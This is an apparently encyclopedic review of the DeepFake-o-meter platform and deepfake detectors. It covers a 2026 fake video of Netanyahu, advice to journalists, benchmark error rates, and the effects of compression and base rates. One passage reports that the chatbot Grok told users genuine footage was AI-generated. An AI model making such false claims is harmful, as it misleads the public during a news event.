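In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a video purportedly showed security-camera footage of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, dying in a bunker. Alphonso (2026), in *'CCTV Footage' Claiming To Show Netanyahu Dying In A Bunker Is AI-Generated*, reported for BOOM that four DeepFake-o-meter models, which the text does not name, rated it over 95% likely to be fake. The video also had visible errors, with two men vanishing from the picture and a general pointing at a falling slab instead of taking cover. The supposed Al Jazeera broadcast had the wrong logo and spelled the prime minister's name "Netan Yaho". BOOM found no Al Jazeera report of his death, and Netanyahu's accounts were posting new videos of him.

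Many people did not believe those either. A blurry freeze-frame from a speech on 12 March had seemed to show six fingers on Netanyahu's hand. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that the footage was AI-generated. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up his hands, and viewers pointed to new supposed errors, such as coffee that did not move in the cup.

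*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes how experts checked the café video. BOOM sent it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service of the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. They used several kinds of detector, including some that look for face swaps, altered lips or inconsistent pixels. Some flagged anomalies, such as odd pixels around the coffee cup. The experts attributed these to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and thought the smooth skin and blurred background came from a phone's portrait mode. All three teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic.

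Chowdhury does not say whether any of the teams used DeepFake-o-meter, so the case does not test the platform itself. But the platform hosts similar kinds of detectors, and it does not provide an expert to explain details that look suspicious, such as the coffee cup. Someone who uploaded the café video and received one high score could have taken it as proof that the rumours were true. It is hard to tell how often such mistakes happen from the fact-checks that cite the platform, because nearly all of them concern fakes.

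### Advice to journalists

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reviewed research on detection tools in *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). The center lists DeepFake-o-meter among the available tools and warns that none can reliably catch AI-generated content. It recommends treating a detector with a high degree of scepticism, as one tool among many.

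In a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi, journalists with access to detection tools sometimes relied on them too heavily when checking suspicious videos, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks had been inconclusive. A result that contradicted their other findings often left them more uncertain. Relying too heavily on a result that matches a first instinct is a particular risk on the DeepFake-o-meter, where nearly 90% of uploads already look fake to the user. The platform gives several scores, so a user can easily find one that confirms the suspicion.

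WITNESS has given similar advice since its researchers shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente tested public detectors in February 2024. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* (2024) describes a test in which a tool labelled a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama "not a deepfake" after they lowered the video's resolution and cut off the end. Ordinary sharing on social media can degrade a file in similar ways, so a low score for a much-copied clip is weak evidence that it is genuine. In the version of the article republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the researchers also complain that most online tools disclose too little about their development for users to judge the results, though this applies less to DeepFake-o-meter.

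Bayer and Schild advise finding the original file or the earliest high-quality upload before submitting anything, since editing and sharing weaken the traces detectors look for. They found that DeepFake-o-meter offers only video detectors for a video file, and these mainly examine the picture. A reporter who suspects a cloned voice therefore needs to extract the soundtrack and submit it separately, as BOOM and NewsMeter did. For a second opinion, Bayer and Schild suggest contacting a detector's developers or the WITNESS response force.

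Lyu advised Tuquero's readers to ask where a recording came from and whether independent sources support it. He also suggested listening for missing breaths, odd pauses and changes in room acoustics. Such clues are likely to become less useful. In January 2026 he predicted that scammers would use synthetic people who respond in real time on video calls, and wrote that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate" (University at Buffalo). Better generators may not produce faults like the fading teeth and vanishing men that helped fact-checkers in 2026. Tracing a clip to its source will still work where a forger has altered real footage, as in Ladakh. A fully generated scene has no original to find, and fact-checkers cannot expect every maker to admit to the fabrication as the owner of the Facebook page did.

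## What controlled tests of the detectors show

In controlled tests, researchers run a detector on files they have already labelled as real or fake, so they can measure its error rates, which newsroom cases can't provide. They ran most of these tests on their own computers, not on the website. The tests cover five of the 18 detectors the platform offered in June 2024.

### How to read AUC

Most of the studies report AUC. To compute it, researchers pair every fake file in the test with every real one and count how often the fake has the higher score:

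AUC = (pairs in which the fake scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a detector gives three fakes scores of 90%, 70% and 40%, and two real files scores of 60% and 30%. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a real file, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score real files higher than fakes.

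AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between detectors that use the percentage scale differently. But a detector with a perfect AUC of 1 can still mislead users. If it gives every real file 80% and every fake 90%, anyone who treats scores above 50% as fake would reject every real file.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The broadest test on media that circulated online, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, March 2025), used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Many files came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit's free detection site, and others came from posts on X that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. Someone had therefore suspected each file, as with most uploads to DeepFake-o-meter. Among the images and videos, the researchers kept only those with photorealistic faces, so the collection does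 not test detectors on scenes without people.

Seven people labelled the files. They searched for the original source, consulted fact-checks and looked for signs of AI such as merged fingers or lips out of step with the voice. They left out files they could not classify as real or fake. The team leader reviewed a tenth of the files and disagreed with the original label for 7% of videos, 8% of audio files and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were about whether to call a file "unknown". One reviewer chose "real" and the other "fake" for only 2% of videos, less than 1% of audio files and no images.

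The audio labels are less reliable. Labellers could not always tell a cloned voice from a skilled impersonator. If no source settled the question, they labelled a recording fake only when it had suspicious features and at least two commercial detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake. If the commercial detectors missed a cloned voice, it might therefore not be labelled fake, which makes those detectors look better than they are. The effect on other audio detectors is harder to predict.

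Four of the methods tested are also in the list of the platform's detectors that Ju and colleagues published. The platform's CLIP-ViT is called UFD in the benchmark.

| Detector | Original test material | AUC on original tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT (UFD) | GAN and diffusion images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| NPR | GAN and diffusion images | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| FTCN | Celebrity face-swap videos | 0.87 | 0.50 |
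| RawNet2 | ASVspoof 2019 speech | 0.99 | 0.53 |

All four detectors did about as well as guessing. CLIP-ViT flagged 99.9% of the fake images and 99% of the real ones as fake. NPR flagged 29% of the fake images and 22% of the real ones. FTCN flagged about a third of both the fake and the real videos. RawNet2 had an equal error rate of 48%, where guessing would give 50%.

No other open detector did much better without retraining. The text of Chandra and colleagues' paper gives the highest AUC as 0.58, but the tables list 0.63 for GenConViT, a video detector that is not among the platform's 18. They also tested DistilDIRE, a smaller and faster version of the platform's DIRE detector. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.52, so DIRE may not fill the platform's gap in detecting diffusion images as well as its design suggests.

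The tested versions of the detectors probably match those on the platform. Chandra and colleagues used the developers' published code and pretrained models, and the platform also hosts published methods. The platform's RawNet2 was trained on ASVspoof 2019, the dataset used for its original score in the table. However, the lab may have updated some detectors since 2024, and only comparing the trained model files could confirm an exact match.

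The best commercial systems correctly classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio files, although a supplementary table gives 86% for the best image system. None reached 90%, which the researchers took as the minimum accuracy of trained analysts because their labellers disagreed on fewer than one file in ten.

### Political deepfakes

A smaller benchmark from Purdue University, released in October 2025, contains 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents, mostly American (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Fit for Purpose?*). Ten paid annotators labelled them, and specialists in political deepfakes reviewed the doubtful cases. The "fake" label includes memes and ordinary Photoshop edits, which many of the detectors were never designed to catch.

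The team tested 12 academic detectors and three from DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme, which also helped to fund DeepFake-o-meter. SRM had the highest AUC for images, 74.78%, and PG-FDD had the highest for videos, 73.67%. Neither detector is in the platform's published lists. The DARPA detectors had AUCs of at most 57% for images and 66% for videos.

Of the methods in this group, the platform hosts only the CLIP-based one, here called UnivFD. It scored 49% on images and 70% on videos. However, the tested version was trained on AI-Face, a recent collection of real and generated faces, while the platform's CLIP-ViT was trained on ProGAN images, so these scores are evidence about the approach but not about the hosted detector.

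All these figures are imprecise because only 18 of the images and 27 of the videos were real. The academic detectors also skipped images in which the software found no face. Their published percentages are consistent with 188 remaining images, only 15 of them real. With so few real images, SRM's score has a margin of error of at least about 10 percentage points either way, by a standard approximation. Accuracy is even less informative, since a program that labeled every image fake would be right 92% of the time.

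Several commercial tools did well on images, with AUCs of up to 96%, but video was harder. Hive, which BOOM uses alongside DeepFake-o-meter, had the best video AUC of the three commercial tools tested, at 78%. At its normal threshold it still missed about two thirds of the fake videos. (Lin and colleagues describe this figure as real videos flagged as fake, but a model that called everything fake scored zero on the same measure, so it must count missed fakes.)

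### Compression, resizing and enhancement

Pirogov and Artemev (2025), who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, examined how altering a fake after making it affects detection in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*. They made more than 500,000 face-swap images with two popular programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six open detectors on them, including SBI, the blending detector that DeepFake-o-meter hosts.

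SBI was the best of the six on unaltered SimSwap images. The researchers then altered the fakes in three ways: JPEG compression, sharpening with a face-enhancement program, and shrinking to 128 pixels.

| Condition of the fakes | SBI's AUC, SimSwap | SBI's AUC, Inswapper |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.955 | 0.759 |
| JPEG compression | 0.855 | 0.639 |
| Enhanced | 0.777 | 0.724 |
| Shrunk | 0.386 | 0.335 |

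Shrinking an image removes fine detail, probably including the seams SBI detects. SBI's AUC then fell well below 0.5, meaning it usually scored the shrunken fakes as more genuine than real photographs.

The comparison is somewhat artificial because Pirogov and Artemev altered only the fakes, whereas a social network compresses real and fake pictures alike. Their test is closer to a case where a forger deliberately degrades a file. Some of the change in AUC may reflect a difference in quality between the real and fake pictures, and compression raised the scores of some other detectors.

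SBI had an AUC of 0.955 on unaltered SimSwap images but an accuracy of only 70% at a threshold of 50%, so AUC alone is not enough to judge a detector. The paper's other figures imply that, at that threshold, SBI caught about 99% of the fakes but also flagged about 60% of the genuine photographs. If the hosted version behaves the same way, a score somewhat above 50% from SBI is weak evidence of a face swap.

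### Why the detectors fail

The clearest cause is that the detectors were not trained on output from the generators now in use. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, FTCN and GenConViT were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from a diffusion model. The gap shrank to 5% after the researchers retrained the detectors on part of the collection that included such videos, so the original weakness was mostly due to a lack of suitable training examples.

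In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested three free AI classifiers on 150 images. DeepFake-o-meter was not among them. The classifiers caught between 48% and 70% of all the fakes, but none of them detected any of the ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar service.

Recompression by social media is another cause. About 87% of the images in the Purdue collection had a resolution of only 480p or 720p. Lin and colleagues compared fine patterns in these images with those in laboratory collections and found clear differences between the two sources, for real pictures as well as fakes. The real pictures in laboratory collections are often high-resolution portraits or celebrity photographs. A detector trained on such pictures may misjudge an ordinary compressed snapshot.

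The same team blurred, compressed and rotated their files further and found that most AUCs changed by less than 10%. This is consistent with the Sumsub results, because the political files had already passed through social networks, which had probably degraded them substantially.

Many detectors also analyze only faces, and they tend to classify a whole video as either real or fake. Chandra and colleagues found that video detectors were 31% less accurate when a video mixed real and altered faces, and 17% less accurate when something other than a face was altered, such as an object or the background. Retraining on more recent examples reduced the gap for mixed faces to 17%, but it will not fix a detector that never examines the altered part of the picture, and the gap for other alterations grew to 35%.

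For audio, the researchers could analyse only the retrained detectors, because the originals performed too poorly to reveal any pattern. Background music, which a forger can easily add, reduced accuracy by 18%, mainly because the detectors missed more fakes. Accuracy was also 7% lower for languages other than English, which matters for the South Asian fact-checkers who use the platform. Many errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

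### Retraining and newer results

In September 2025, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung published *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, which returned to the CLIP-based approach to detecting fake images. That approach had reached only 63% accuracy when Chandra's team retrained it. They trained on 60% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images and tested on the other 40%. Calling every image fake would have scored 61%. With better training settings, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the 82% they cite for the best commercial system.

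The improved detector differs from the one on DeepFake-o-meter. Castaneda and colleagues adjusted the entire network and report that this worked better than training only the last layer, the one added to CLIP. Their best model had an AUC of 0.89 and could catch more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any real test images. This could be useful to a newsroom that wants to avoid false accusations.

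Their training and test images came from the same websites in the same year, however, so the test does not show how the model would handle new sources or the generators of 2026. It does show that an open method can compete with commercial ones when trained on suitable examples. Chandra's own retraining also improved two other methods on the platform, raising RawNet2's AUC from 0.53 to 0.88 and FTCN's from 0.50 to 0.71.

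If old training data is the main problem, a detector needs regular retraining. The company BitMind has built its product around this idea. Its paper *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Successive versions of the detector also improved on fakes from generators that were missing from a fixed comparison model's training data, with AUC rising from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video.

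These are a company's tests of its own product, but Miyachi and Uys acknowledge a weakness. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of real videos, the system caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. BitMind's public tool, probably in an earlier version, caught 52% of the fakes in Rettinger's test of three classifiers.

Commercial systems also led in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a test of 36 models on 100 deliberately difficult images. DRCT, the open detector with the highest AUC (0.87), caught only 35% of the fakes at the standard threshold. Deshmukh and colleagues considered NPR and the CLIP-based detector but did not run them, so the test provides no direct evidence about the platform's models.

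Tests on the website are much smaller. Deutsche Welle used ten recordings, and *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* used ten confirmed deepfakes and ten authentic videos of politicians and celebrities. Samples this small cannot establish an error rate. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all genuine videos would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten authentic ones.

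### What a flag is worth

Even a known error rate does not tell a user how likely a flagged file is to be fake. That also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the files being checked. If p is the base rate, s the share of fakes that the detector flags and f the share of real files that it flags, then

probability that a flagged file is fake = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a detector flags 80% of fakes and 20% of real files. These rates are invented and much better than those of the four hosted detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024. If 900 of 1,000 files are fake, the detector flags 720 fakes and 20 real files, so a flagged file has a 97% chance of being fake. If only 100 are fake, it flags 80 fakes and 180 real files, and the chance drops to 31%.

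A high base rate of fakes makes a low score less reliable. When nine in ten files are fake, the same detector passes 180 fakes and 80 real files, so a file with a low score still has a 69% chance of being fake.

The share of the platform's uploads that are actually fake is unknown. Users suspected that nearly 90% of their uploads were fake, but such suspicions are unreliable. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, which also consists of files that people had doubts about, 61% of the images, 47% of the videos and 39% of the audio files were labelled fake. If 47% of the platform's uploads were fake, a file flagged by the illustrative detector would have a 78% chance of being fake.

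Running several detectors can help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one file in ten is fake and three detectors with the illustrative rates all flag the same file. If their errors are independent, all three flag 51% of the fakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.8% of the real files (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Among 1,000 files, that is about 51 fakes and 7 real files, so the probability that the file is fake rises from 31% with one detector to 88% with three. However, requiring all three flags would miss almost half of the fakes.

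If the three detectors always err together, they flag the same 80 fakes and the same 180 real files, and the probability that a flagged file is fake stays at 31%. Detectors with shared training data, such as the platform's ProGAN-trained image models, probably fall between this case and fully independent errors. The studies above score each detector separately, so they do not show how often the platform's detectors make the same mistake.

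Agreement between detectors also means little when one of them flags almost everything. CLIP-ViT flagged 99% of the real images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, so a flag from it would barely change the odds that an image is fake. A flag from the NPR detector would raise a file's chance of being fake from 10% to about 13%, based on its measured error rates.

A person may give a better second opinion than another similar detector. In the test by Rettinger and colleagues, an experienced investigator correctly judged 94% of the 150 images by eye before seeing any tool's results. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time.
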